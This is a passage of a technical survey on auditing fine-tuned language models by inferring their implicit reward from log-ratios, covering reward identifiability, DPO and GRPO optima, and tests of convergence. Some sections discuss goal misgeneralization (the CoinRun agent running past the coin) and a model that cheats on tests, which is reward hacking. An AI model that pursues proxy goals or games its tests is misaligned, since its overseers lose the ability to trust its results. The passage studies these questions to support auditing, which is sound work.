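where $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each next state. The chosen numbers $v(s)$ turn out to be the values of the states under that reward. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities. The remaining $n$ numbers are free. In effect, the policy reveals how good an action is overall but not how much of that comes from immediate reward and how much from the states it leads to.

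The paper demonstrates this with a randomly generated problem that has 10 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. The researchers gave their algorithm the exact optimal policy and transition probabilities, then fitted a reward from six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy with errors on the order of 0.0001 but did not match the true reward. More data could not have helped, since the algorithm already had the exact policy and transition probabilities.

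The researchers then added a second policy, optimal for the same reward but with a discount factor of 0.25, which gives much less weight to the future. With both policies, all six runs recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller than before. Cao and colleagues prove that a second environment can serve the same purpose if its transition probabilities differ enough from those of the first.

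For the file-searching agent, let $x$ be the reward for finding the file and $y$ the reward for an error, with guessing worth 0. When the tool succeeds half the time, the log-ratios of searching and guessing differ by 1, so $0.5x + 0.5y = 1$. Infinitely many pairs $(x, y)$ satisfy this equation, including $(2, 0)$ and $(-8, 10)$. Suppose the developers train a second agent on the same reward with a tool that succeeds 90% of the time, and the difference is 1.8. Then $0.9x + 0.1y = 1.8$, and the only solution to both equations is $x = 2$ and $y = 0$.

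An outside auditor rarely has such a pair of agents. The method requires the same reward in both training runs, known transition probabilities and two optimal policies. Cao and colleagues also warn that the equations can be badly conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the inferred reward. For example, the two equations would be almost the same if the second tool had succeeded 51% of the time.

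Restrictions on the reward can replace the second policy. One restriction is that the reward depends on the state but not the action. Most policies are not optimal for any such reward, so the policy can show that this assumption is false. If the assumption holds and the actions have varied enough effects, the policy determines the reward up to a constant. Another restriction, for tasks of fixed length, is that the same action in the same state earns the same reward at every time. This doesn't narrow down the reward for plain text, because the state is everything written so far and never recurs. A useful restriction for text has to refer to features that different states share, such as whether an answer contains an insult.

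### Using an advantage as a reward

An investigator might train a new agent on a recovered advantage as though it were the original reward. Knox and colleagues analyse this substitution for agents without a KL penalty in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. For these agents, the best action in every state has an advantage of exactly zero, and all other actions have negative advantages. No sequence of actions can then have a total above zero, and an agent reaches zero by taking the best action at each step. The same policies are therefore optimal for the exact advantage and for the original reward. Agents even learn faster from the advantage, because it includes an action's long-term consequences in the immediate score.

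The substitution becomes risky when the advantage is only an estimate. Preference data do not determine its overall level, since adding a constant to every step leaves comparisons between equally long sequences unchanged. If the estimate is slightly too high, an agent can earn a positive total by repeatedly returning to the same state, so its best policy never finishes the task. If it is too low, every extra step reduces the total, and the best policy ends the episode even when the agent should continue.

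Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid-shaped environments. They compared agents that maximised the estimated advantage over the whole future with agents that took the action with the highest estimate. Performance differed in 75 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which agent would do better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive total and whether the task called for stopping. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of an episode moved the estimates towards the correct level but did not fully correct them. An auditor can introduce the same bias by shifting an agent's log-ratios so that they average zero per step, because the shift rewards or penalises long episodes.

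Knox and colleagues also reinterpret the RLHF used for chat models. Developers treat the reward model's score as a reward and train the chat model as if the conversation ended after each reply. Knox and colleagues find no justification for ignoring later turns if the score is a reward. But if people judge a reply partly by where it will lead, the score is an advantage, which already includes the value of later turns, so ignoring them is correct. The code is the same under both interpretations. Even an auditor who recovered the developers' score exactly would not know whether it measured the quality of the reply alone or also where the conversation would lead.

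### Goals and flaws in planning

All the ambiguities so far remain even when the investigator knows that the agent is optimal. Without that knowledge, the ambiguity is much greater. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study how to infer human preferences from behaviour, but their mathematics applies to any agent. They describe an agent by a reward and a *planner*, which is a rule that turns a reward into a policy and contains all the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy, and every possible reward fits it, because some planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

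The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward together. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so this program cannot be much shorter than the shortest one for the policy alone. Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum:

- The planner ignores the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere.
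- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else.

The implicit reward resembles the second explanation. It comes directly from the policy, and the policy is flawless by its standard.

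Choosing the simplest explanation also does not distinguish a goal from its opposite, because reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back adds almost nothing to the program. For example, a model that answers most questions correctly but makes mistakes in long sums might aim for correct answers and be poor at arithmetic, or it might aim for wrong answers and usually fail, succeeding only on long sums. These explanations are about equally simple, and observing the model in more situations does not help, because both predict the same behaviour everywhere.

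Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify the strength of every bias, including why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They support this with examples and present it as a conjecture. The result about opposite goals does not depend on it.

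One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, so one can design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to languages in which operations such as reversing a reward are short. Anyone who relies on the objection would have to justify using a language that makes one explanation easy to state, which amounts to assuming the answer.

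People also routinely agree about what others want and where they go wrong. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about plausible goals and approximate rationality that observation alone could not have supplied. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few will be enough. One approach they mention starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of an agent with systematic flaws. Assuming that a model is exactly optimal is extreme by comparison, since it rules out every flaw in advance.

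There is a stronger reply for fine-tuned models. The process that turned the training reward into a policy is a program, so researchers can run it on rewards they choose and see what policies result. They know that standard methods make high-reward responses more probable, which gives them independent evidence for rejecting the opposite reward. This reply works for the training reward but not for what the trained model itself is trying to achieve, because the planner is then somewhere inside the network rather than in a program that someone wrote.

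### From the training reward to the model's goal

An auditor who has correctly identified the training reward may still be wrong about the model's goal. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers gave the agent 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent often missed it and ran skilfully to the end. In training, reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward, so an optimal agent could have learned to pursue either.

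More varied training makes this failure less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the result, then placed the coins at random within the last fifth of each level, which was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on the original levels, with the coin at the end, then kept learning on the new levels without any reward information from them. It learned to pursue the coin. The standard agent in that study did 3.63% better than the baseline, but the improvement may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Both agents had the same reward information but learned different goals.

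The result shows that an agent can behave optimally in training and still have the wrong goal. But these agents played a single simple game, and a little variation in training largely fixed the problem, so we can't conclude that language models often acquire wrong goals. Variation helps only if developers think to vary the relevant features. For example, a verifier that runs a fixed set of tests on a program gives the same reward for solving the problem as for passing the tests, unless some training problems distinguish the two.

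Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training does not make reward the agent's goal. The essay concerns methods such as PPO, in which reward determines how strongly each update reinforces the agent's recent choices. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, and those were probably about rubbish and bins. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if they were already influencing the robot's actions. Turner therefore expects capable agents to care mainly about things that accompanied reward in training.

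The essay also answers the argument that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, like reaching the coin or the end of the level. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet it produced people who want many other things. Turner also points out that the theorems guaranteeing convergence to an optimal policy assume much more exploration than real agents can do. An agent that never tries a drug receives no update towards taking it, however large the reward would have been.

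Turner's argument does not apply to algorithms that plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward, because reward is their target by design. Turner also had not analysed RL that starts from a pretrained language model, and accepted that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward, since reward would be one of the few things the tasks had in common. A reviewer whose comments were posted with *Reward is not the optimization target* accepted the central point but thought the essay went somewhat too far, because there are reasonable arguments for taking reward maximisation seriously as a hypothesis. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) restates the claim more narrowly, saying that current methods do not *necessarily* produce a system that acts to maximise its reward. It adds that researchers are trying to build systems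 that do, and may look for another method if one fails.

The narrower claim is enough to show that we can't infer that a model pursues a reward from the fact that it was trained on it. Behaviour in training cannot settle which goal a model has. A model that cheats on a set of tests may be aiming for a high score, or training may have strengthened a trick that worked, and the log-ratio for cheating could be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an investigator needs situations in which reward is separated from the things that usually accompany it, as when the researchers moved the coin. The log-ratios in those situations reflect how the network generalised. In CoinRun they would favour running past the coin to the wall, even though that never earned the agent any points.

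## Testing whether the model is near its assumed optimum

An investigator who knows the reward, for example because the developers published their verifier, can measure how far the trained model falls short of the assumed optimum.

### The gap as a divergence from the optimum

As the derivation of the best policy showed, the optimality gap for a single response is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

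Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, extends the identity to agents whose tools and users reply unpredictably. It can be proved by comparing the probabilities of whole episodes. An episode's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's reply probabilities. The replies have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio:

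$$\log \frac{P^{\pi}(\tau)}{P^{*}(\tau)} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

At the optimum, $\beta \log \pi^*$ equals $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \tilde{Q}^* - V^*$. Multiplying the sum by $\beta$ and substituting gives

$$\sum_t \left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \tilde{Q}^*(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_t)\right].$$

The last step is to average over the episodes that $\pi$ produces. Since $\tilde{Q}^*$ is the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state, and luck averages to zero, the values cancel between successive steps, leaving only the starting value $V^*(s_0)$. The average is therefore the optimum's score, $V^*(s_0)$, minus the score of $\pi$, which is its expected reward net of the KL penalty.

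A model can score almost as well as the optimal policy and still have very different log-ratios. For example, with $\beta = 0.001$, a gap of 0.01, equivalent to one percentage point of success, allows a KL divergence of 10 between the two policies.

### Estimating the gap when the reward is known

The model's own score is easy to estimate: draw responses from it, subtract $\beta$ times the log-ratio from each reward, and average. The optimum's score is $\beta \log Z$, and $Z$ is an average over the reference model's responses. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, estimate it from $N$ reference samples as

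$$\hat{V} = \beta \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\big(r(y_i)/\beta\big)\right).$$

Brantley and colleagues use the estimate to train models, with eight samples per problem, but an auditor can use the same formula. The logarithm makes the estimate too low on average. Brantley and colleagues show that this bias shrinks quickly as the number of samples $N$ grows, if the reference model has a reasonable chance of solving the problem.

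The estimate fails when the samples are unlikely to include a high-reward response. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 5% of the time and $\beta = 0.1$, so the optimum's score is 0.70. Eight samples contain no correct answer 66% of the time, and the estimate is then 0. One correct answer raises it to 0.79. For a pass/fail reward, it is better to estimate the success rate from many samples and calculate $Z$ from that.

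The optimum's score is harder to estimate when rewards are graded. Suppose the reference model's responses have normally distributed rewards with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and $\beta = 0.1$. The optimum's score is 5, but the responses that contribute most to $Z$ have rewards near 10, which is ten standard deviations above the mean. In a sample of 1,000 responses, the highest reward will be about 3.2 and the estimate of the optimum's score will be about 2.6. A trained model whose true score is 3 would then appear to beat the optimum, which is impossible, so this result is a sign that the estimate has failed.

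For agents with unpredictable tools, the formula instead goes wrong by treating lucky outcomes as if the policy could choose them. In the earlier example, an agent could search for a file, with a 50% chance of a reward of 2, or guess and earn nothing. The optimum's score was 0.62, but averaging $\exp(r/\beta)$ over complete episodes gives 0.95, and collecting more episodes doesn't remove the error. The correct calculation averages over the tool's replies first, then applies the exponential only to the agent's choices.

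For plain text, an investigator can detect a departure from the optimum without estimating $Z$. At the optimum, the reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio is the same for every response to a prompt, so any variation is evidence that the model is not there. The responses should come from both checkpoints, because a model that has dropped half of the optimum's responses and kept the rest in proportion would show no variation across its own samples.

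The investigator also needs the right $\beta$, and published recipes can be misleading. Brantley and colleagues estimate the optimum's score with $\beta = 0.5$ but train with $\beta = 0.001$. For a problem with a 30% base success rate, their loss would reach zero only if every correct answer became $e^{465}$ times more probable. No policy can do this, so even perfect training could not reach the optimum the loss describes.

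### A test for pass/fail rewards

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimum multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. Writing $p_0$ for the reference model's success rate and $p^*$ for the optimum's,

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

With a base success rate of 30% and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model's odds of success are about 22,000 times the base model's, so it succeeds 99.99% of the time. A trained model that succeeds 70% of the time is far from this optimum. It can score at most 0.666, while the optimal model scores 0.880, so the gap is at least 0.21.

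If the investigator doesn't know $\beta$, they can solve for the value that would make the model optimal. A rise in success from 30% to 70% multiplies the odds by 5.4, which implies $\beta = 0.59$. If the same model went from 5% to 60% on a second problem, the odds there would rise by a factor of 28.5, which implies $\beta = 0.30$. With $\beta = 0.59$, the second problem should have reached 22%, and with $\beta = 0.30$, the first should have reached 92%. No single $\beta$ fits both, so the model is not the exact optimum for this reward. A drop in success on even one problem would rule out every $\beta$, because the optimum never makes success less likely.

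Sampling error can produce a false alarm. The two problems would agree on $\beta$ if the second had a true base rate of 21.6% instead of 5%. At that rate, 20 samples would contain at most one correct answer about 5% of the time, but five or fewer correct answers in 100 samples would be very unlikely.

Another check is to compare the model's KL divergence from the reference model with the optimum's. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) shows that the optimum's divergence equals its expected reward divided by $\beta$, minus $\log Z$, and never falls as the penalty weakens. In the first problem, the optimum's divergence is 1.20. A model that answered correctly 70% of the time, but kept the reference model's proportions among correct answers and among wrong ones, would have a divergence of only 0.34. A matching divergence would be only weak evidence that the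 model is near the optimum, because very different models can have the same divergence from the reference.

This test needs success rates on individual training problems before and after a run with a known $\beta$, which published results rarely include. Brantley and colleagues come close to providing them. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with $\beta = 0.001$, a penalty so weak that the optimum would almost never fail a training problem that the base model sometimes solves. On four sets of competition problems, the base model solved 42.5% at least once in 32 attempts. Training raised the average success rate per attempt from 15.2% to 21.6%, still far below what an optimum for those problems would achieve. But these were test problems, so the shortfall may come from poor generalisation as well as from incomplete training.

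### Relative probabilities among correct answers

The optimum multiplies the reference model's probabilities for equally rewarded responses by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. If the reference model solves a problem by algebra twice as often as by geometry, and both solutions earn the same reward, so does the optimum. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) points out that the objective therefore gives no incentive to change these ratios, although trained models' responses do become less diverse.

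For a pass/fail reward, the divergence from the optimum splits into three parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = D(p \,\|\, p^*) + p\,D_{\text{correct}} + (1-p)\,D_{\text{wrong}}.$$

The first term compares the two success rates. $D_{\text{correct}}$ is the divergence between the trained and reference models over their correct answers only, and $D_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same for wrong answers. Neither depends on $\beta$. To estimate $D_{\text{correct}}$, the investigator averages the log-ratio over the trained model's correct answers and subtracts $\log(p/p_0)$. If the model at 70% had also stopped using solutions that held half of the reference model's probability on correct answers, its gap would grow from 0.21 to 0.26.

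This calculation counts any change in wording as a departure. An investigator who cares about solution methods can group responses by method and compare the groups. The result is a lower bound on the full divergence.

Evidence for lost diversity often concerns the chance of at least one success in many attempts, which is slightly different from diversity. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) describes a common pattern in which training raises success on a single attempt, while the chance of at least one success in many attempts stagnates or falls below the base model's. On a training problem, a fall would show that the model is not at its assumed optimum, because the optimum has a higher chance of success than the base model for any number of attempts. An average that stagnates is weaker evidence, and many of the comparisons use test problems. The pattern is also not universal. For the 1.5-billion-parameter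 model of Brantley and colleagues, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 42.5% to between 49% and 55%, depending on the algorithm.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) drew 256 responses per question from two small Qwen models, before and after RL, and grouped them by final answer. The entropy of the answers, a measure of how widely they are spread, fell after training. Some fall is expected at the optimum, since wrong answers should become rare. But entropy also fell on questions that the base model never or almost never solved, and there the trained models often settled on wrong answers. When no response can earn a reward, the optimum is the reference model, so the answers should be as varied as before. If these questions came from the training set, the result is clear evidence against optimality.

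Researchers disagree about the cause. Reward alone does not favour any one of the policies that give only correct answers, so *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that without a KL penalty, the course of training determines which one the model reaches. Training tends to favour answers that were already common. For example, suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1 and a wrong one with probability 0.7, so the average reward is 0.3. A gradient step changes each answer's logit in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.14 for the first correct answer and 0.07 for the second. The first therefore becomes more likely relative to the second, although both earn the same reward.

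*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that maximising expected reward creates the pressure toward collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes it. This is a plausible account of training, but the exact optimum with any positive $\beta$ preserves the reference model's ratios between equally rewarded responses. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) attribute the collapse to the direction of the KL divergence in the gap identity. This divergence averages over the model's own responses, so dropping responses that the optimum would still give lowers the objective only slightly.

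The penalty for missing solutions depends on $\beta$. With a base success rate of 30% and $\beta = 0.1$, a model that drops half of the optimum's responses loses 0.069, slightly more than the 0.059 lost by one that fails 10% of the time. With $\beta = 0.001$, the losses are 0.0007 and about 0.1, so the missing solutions barely affect the objective. Kruszewski and colleagues instead trained models towards an explicit target that removes wrong answers and keeps the proportions among correct ones, using divergences that penalise omissions more heavily. On a theorem-proving benchmark, their method solved a wider range of problems than earlier methods, which supports their explanation but does not rule out the others.

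### Unfinished optimisation

RL directly lowers a bad response's probability only when the model samples it, so it corrects bad responses less often as they become rare. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with DistilGPT2, a very small language model, and a toxicity classifier as the reward. The model completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the total probability of outputs containing a word from a list of mostly swear words, instead of estimating it from samples.

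PPO and a simpler RL algorithm reduced this probability quickly at first, then made little further progress. Zhao and colleagues' method, which uses a second model to find low-reward outputs, continued to reduce it, reaching a much lower level. All the methods reached nearly the same average reward, so an investigator who saw only a flat reward curve would have missed that the probability could still fall much further. The experiment used one prompt and no KL penalty in its main runs, but the mechanism applies wherever training relies on the model's own samples. It most affects rare responses, whose log-ratios an auditor might use to infer what training punished.

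For DPO, a low $\beta$ may also slow convergence. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) analyses simple policies whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features. It separates the errors from limited data, from stopping early and from rewards that the model cannot represent. The bound on the error from stopping early shrinks by a factor of $1 - \beta/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs. With 10,000 pairs and $\beta = 0.1$, ignoring constants, halving that error could take about 69,000 steps. This is a worst-case bound, and real runs may converge much faster, but a low $\beta$ still weakens the theoretical case for assuming convergence.

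### GRPO has a different optimum

The pass/fail test assumes that the algorithm would eventually reach the KL-regularised optimum. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that GRPO would settle on a different policy even with unlimited training. They look for its *fixed points*, the policies that further updates leave unchanged.

One reason is that GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group. The other is how it calculates the KL penalty. For each sampled response, the penalty is $\rho - \log \rho - 1$, where $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. Averaged over the current model's samples, this equals the KL divergence. But training differentiates the expression with the samples held fixed, and so ignores how a change in the weights would alter which responses the model produces. The resulting gradient is that of the reversed divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}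 \,\|\, \pi)$. The fixed point is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1 - A(y)/\beta},$$

where $A(y)$ is the response's expected advantage after GRPO's normalisation. Solving for the advantage gives $A = \beta(1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$, which is not $\beta$ times the log-ratio. The two quantities rank responses in the same order but space them differently, which distorts the inferred reward.

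With an exact KL penalty, the exponential formula applies again, but with the standardised reward in place of the raw one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives this for pass/fail rewards, and *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) derives it for general rewards. For pass/fail rewards with success rate $p$, standardising divides the reward by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the effective penalty strength is $\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which varies from problem to problem.

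The table applies each formula to the two problems above. The second column gives the failure rate for a base success rate of 30% and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Assumed optimum | Failure rate | β implied by 30% → 70% | β implied by 5% → 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-regularised objective | 0.01% | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| GRPO, exact KL penalty | practically zero | 1.29 | 0.61 |
| GRPO as published, large groups | 0.49% | 1.15 | 0.89 |
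| GRPO as published, groups of two | 6.8% | 0.53 | 0.44 |

None of the formulas gives the same $\beta$ for both problems, but the last comes close. A GRPO model trained with groups of two and $\beta = 0.53$ should reach about 52.5% on the second problem instead of 60%, and with 100 samples that difference could be due to chance. An investigator using the ordinary formula would have confidently rejected the same model. The diversity test is less sensitive to the choice of algorithm because all four formulas multiply the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor.

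Knowing the settings makes the test much stronger. Vojnovic and Yun note that a widely used training library had a default $\beta$ of 0.04. At that value, a model at GRPO's fixed point succeeds at least 96% of the time with groups of two, and at least 99.8% with large groups, on any problem the reference model can solve at all. If a model trained with this setting still failed a training problem 30% of the time, it would not have reached GRPO's fixed point either. Their analysis leaves out clipping and does not show that training reaches a fixed point in practice.

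### Clipping in place of a KL penalty

Oh and colleagues' bound of about $\varepsilon^2/2$ for clipped training holds only if every probability ratio to the reference stays within $\varepsilon$ of 1. The clip does not ensure this, because it measures ratios against the policy at the start of each batch rather than against the reference. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a response could become 1.2 times as probable after one batch and about 2.5 times as probable after five. Even within a batch, a ratio can pass the limit, because the clip removes the gain from going further but does not pull the model back.

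In the pass/fail example, a limit on whole responses would let a success rate of 30% rise to 36% at most, so a model at 70% would have broken it. If the limit applies to each token instead, the bound on divergence is 0.02 per token, or 10 for a response of 500 tokens. A divergence of 10 is enough to raise a success rate from one in 22,000 to 100%, so the bound no longer usefully keeps the model near its reference. An auditor can check the token-level assumption directly by scoring sampled text with both checkpoints and counting the tokens whose ratios fall outside the limits.

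A clipped training recipe also has no particular optimum near the reference model. Vojnovic and Yun point out that the clip never takes effect if the updates are small enough. The objective is then the reward alone, so the log-ratios among correct answers reflect the course of training. For these models, $\beta$ is zero, and the gap is the amount by which the model's reward falls short of the maximum.

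### Policies that the weights cannot express

DPO can go wrong even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third. The trained model has one adjustable parameter, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Making the first response more likely therefore makes the second less likely, and vice versa.

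Suppose almost all the preference data compare the first response with the third. People usually prefer the first, so DPO increases $\theta$ until the log-ratios match that preference. This also lowers the probability of the second response, which isn't part of the comparison. With $\beta = 10$, the probabilities become about 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33. The second response, which is the best, is now the least likely, and the average reward has dropped from 2 to 1.97. An investigator reading the log-ratios would infer that training rewarded the first response most and the second least.

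DPO raises the gap from 0.033 to 0.098, while the best policy this model can express has a gap of 0.025. RL against the correct reward would have moved $\theta$ in the opposite direction. DPO would also have moved $\theta$ in the right direction if most of the data had compared the first response with the second.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, also find that the choice of pairs affects the gap, but they assume that the model can express the optimum. Under that assumption, poorly chosen pairs make learning less efficient, but more data still bring the model closer to the optimum. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, more data of the same kind only make the wrong answer more certain. Their one-parameter model is an extreme case and does not show how often large networks reverse preferences, but it does show that a fully converged DPO loss is not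 evidence that the log-ratios rank responses correctly.

### How well DPO models rank responses

Measurements on real models also show a shortfall. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) examined how often preference-trained models give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Even the exact optimum would not always do so, because it adjusts the reference model's probabilities. If 70% of people prefer a response and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum multiplies that response's probability relative to the alternative by about 4,800. It still ranks the pair wrongly if the reference model favoured the alternative by a larger factor.

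The researchers calculated the ranking accuracy the models would have at the optimum and compared it with their actual accuracy. Many leading models of the time fell short by 19 to 59 percentage points. DPO rarely reversed a wrong ranking, and its loss function helps explain why. If the reference model makes the rejected response $e^{30}$ times more probable than the preferred one, which can easily happen with long texts, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ reverses the ranking only when the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to below 0.05. For a factor of $e^{50}$, the loss must fall below 0.007.

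These figures are based on the models' raw probabilities. A model can give the preferred response a lower probability than the other response but a higher log-ratio, so low accuracy does not by itself show that the implicit reward is wrong. How far the model's accuracy falls below the optimum's is better evidence, because even the optimum would rank some pairs wrongly.

Gopalan and colleagues later tested three open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. When they trained and tested on different parts of RewardBench 2, a set of preferred and rejected responses, DPO improved ranking accuracy by 55% to 77% relative to the base models. When they trained on a different preference dataset, the two Llama models improved by only about 14%, and the smallest model, from the Qwen family, became 8% less accurate. Their modified method, AuxDPO, adds a free adjustment to the reward of each training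 response, so the policy's log-ratios alone no longer have to fit every preference. AuxDPO improved accuracy by 18% to 43% after training on the other dataset. This suggests that the limits of the policy class matter in real networks, although the extra variables may help for other reasons. Because they did not compare the models with the exact optimum, their results do not show whether the earlier shortfall has narrowed.

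## Estimating how a shortfall distorts the inferred reward

A real model falls somewhat short of its assumed optimum, so its implicit reward differs from the training reward. The optimality gap is a poor predictor of the size of this difference. Two models with the same gap can have very different errors, and sometimes the model with the larger gap yields the more accurate inferred reward.

### Large errors behind a small gap

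For a real model $\pi$ and an optimum $\pi^*$, the implicit reward of a response splits into three parts:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = r(y) - \beta \log Z + \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The first two terms are what the investigator would infer if the model were optimal, and the last term is the error. By the gap identity, this error averaged over the model's own responses equals the optimality gap. Positive and negative errors partly cancel in that average, and rare responses get little weight.

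In the three-response example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and $\beta = 1$, the optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. Suppose the real model gives them probabilities of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45. Its gap is only 0.019, and it has made 94% of the possible improvement over the reference model. Yet its inferred reward rises by only 0.69 from A to B and 0.81 from B to C, although both true increases are 1.

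The inferred reward can be much further off for rare responses. If the optimum gives a response one time in a million and the real model gives it one time in ten thousand, the inferred reward is 4.6 too high, but the response adds only about 0.0004 to the gap. Underestimates can be arbitrarily large. If the optimum gives a response one time in ten thousand and the real model gives it with probability $10^{-20}$, the inferred reward is 37 too low, but the response adds only about 0.0001 to the gap. As a rule of thumb, if the gap is $G$, the model could have dropped any one response whose optimal probability is below $G/\beta$, which is about 2% for the model above.

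A very weak penalty distorts the inference even for common responses. Brantley and colleagues trained with $\beta = 0.001$. If, at that setting, the reference model solves a problem 30% of the time and the trained model solves it 99% of the time, the gap is about 0.01. The log-ratios of correct and wrong answers differ by 5.4, so the inferred reward for being correct is 0.0054 instead of 1. If the trained model solved a second problem with the same base rate only 90% of the time, the log-ratios would differ by 3.0, and an investigator might conclude that the developers valued the first problem almost twice as highly.

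A shortfall is less likely to reverse the inferred order of two responses than to distort the inferred difference between their rewards. If one response earns $\Delta$ more than another, the inferred order reverses only when the ratio of their probabilities is wrong by a factor of more than $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$. That factor is 2.7 when $\Delta$ equals $\beta$ and about 22,000 when $\Delta$ is ten times $\beta$. In the weak-penalty example, the investigator still learns that correct answers earned more than wrong ones.

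### Early stopping that does no harm

Whether an unfinished run misleads the investigator depends on the path training takes. If each update multiplies every response's probability by $\exp(\eta r)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities, the log-ratio after $k$ updates is $k\eta r$ plus a constant. Differences between log-ratios are therefore proportional to differences in reward throughout training. Stopping early changes only their scale, as if $\beta$ were $1/(k\eta)$.

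The *natural policy gradient* updates the policy this way. It measures the size of an update by the change in the policy's probabilities instead of its weights. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) writes the method's updates in the multiplicative form and shows how they accumulate in the exponent.

A KL penalty preserves the proportions of the inferred reward. The penalty makes each update also pull the policy part of the way back to the reference, and the log-ratio differences grow towards $1/\beta$ times the reward differences. With $\beta = 1$ and ten updates of size 0.1, both steps in the three-response example are 0.65. This model's gap is 0.039, twice that of the model with probabilities 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, but its inferred reward has exactly the right proportions.

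For a model that chooses one word at a time, the exponent contains the Q-values of every policy that training passed through, and these change during training. Let A be "No", B "Yes, maybe" and C "Yes, certainly", as before. At the start, "Yes" leads to an average reward of 1.4, because the reference model usually continues with "maybe". A single update of size 1 uses this initial average, so the inferred reward rises by 0.88 from A to B and by 1 from B to C. With many small updates, the Q-value of "Yes" rises as the continuation improves, and the two steps become equal.

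The small-step result extends to agents whose tools return unpredictable results, provided that episodes are finite and undiscounted. After updates of total size $t$, the accumulated Q-values satisfy the same equations as $t$ times the optimal Q-values for $\beta = 1/t$. As training continues, the policy is therefore exactly optimal for the same reward under a weaker and weaker penalty. An agent that stops training early is optimal for a larger $\beta$ than if it had trained longer.

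### The distortion from plain gradients

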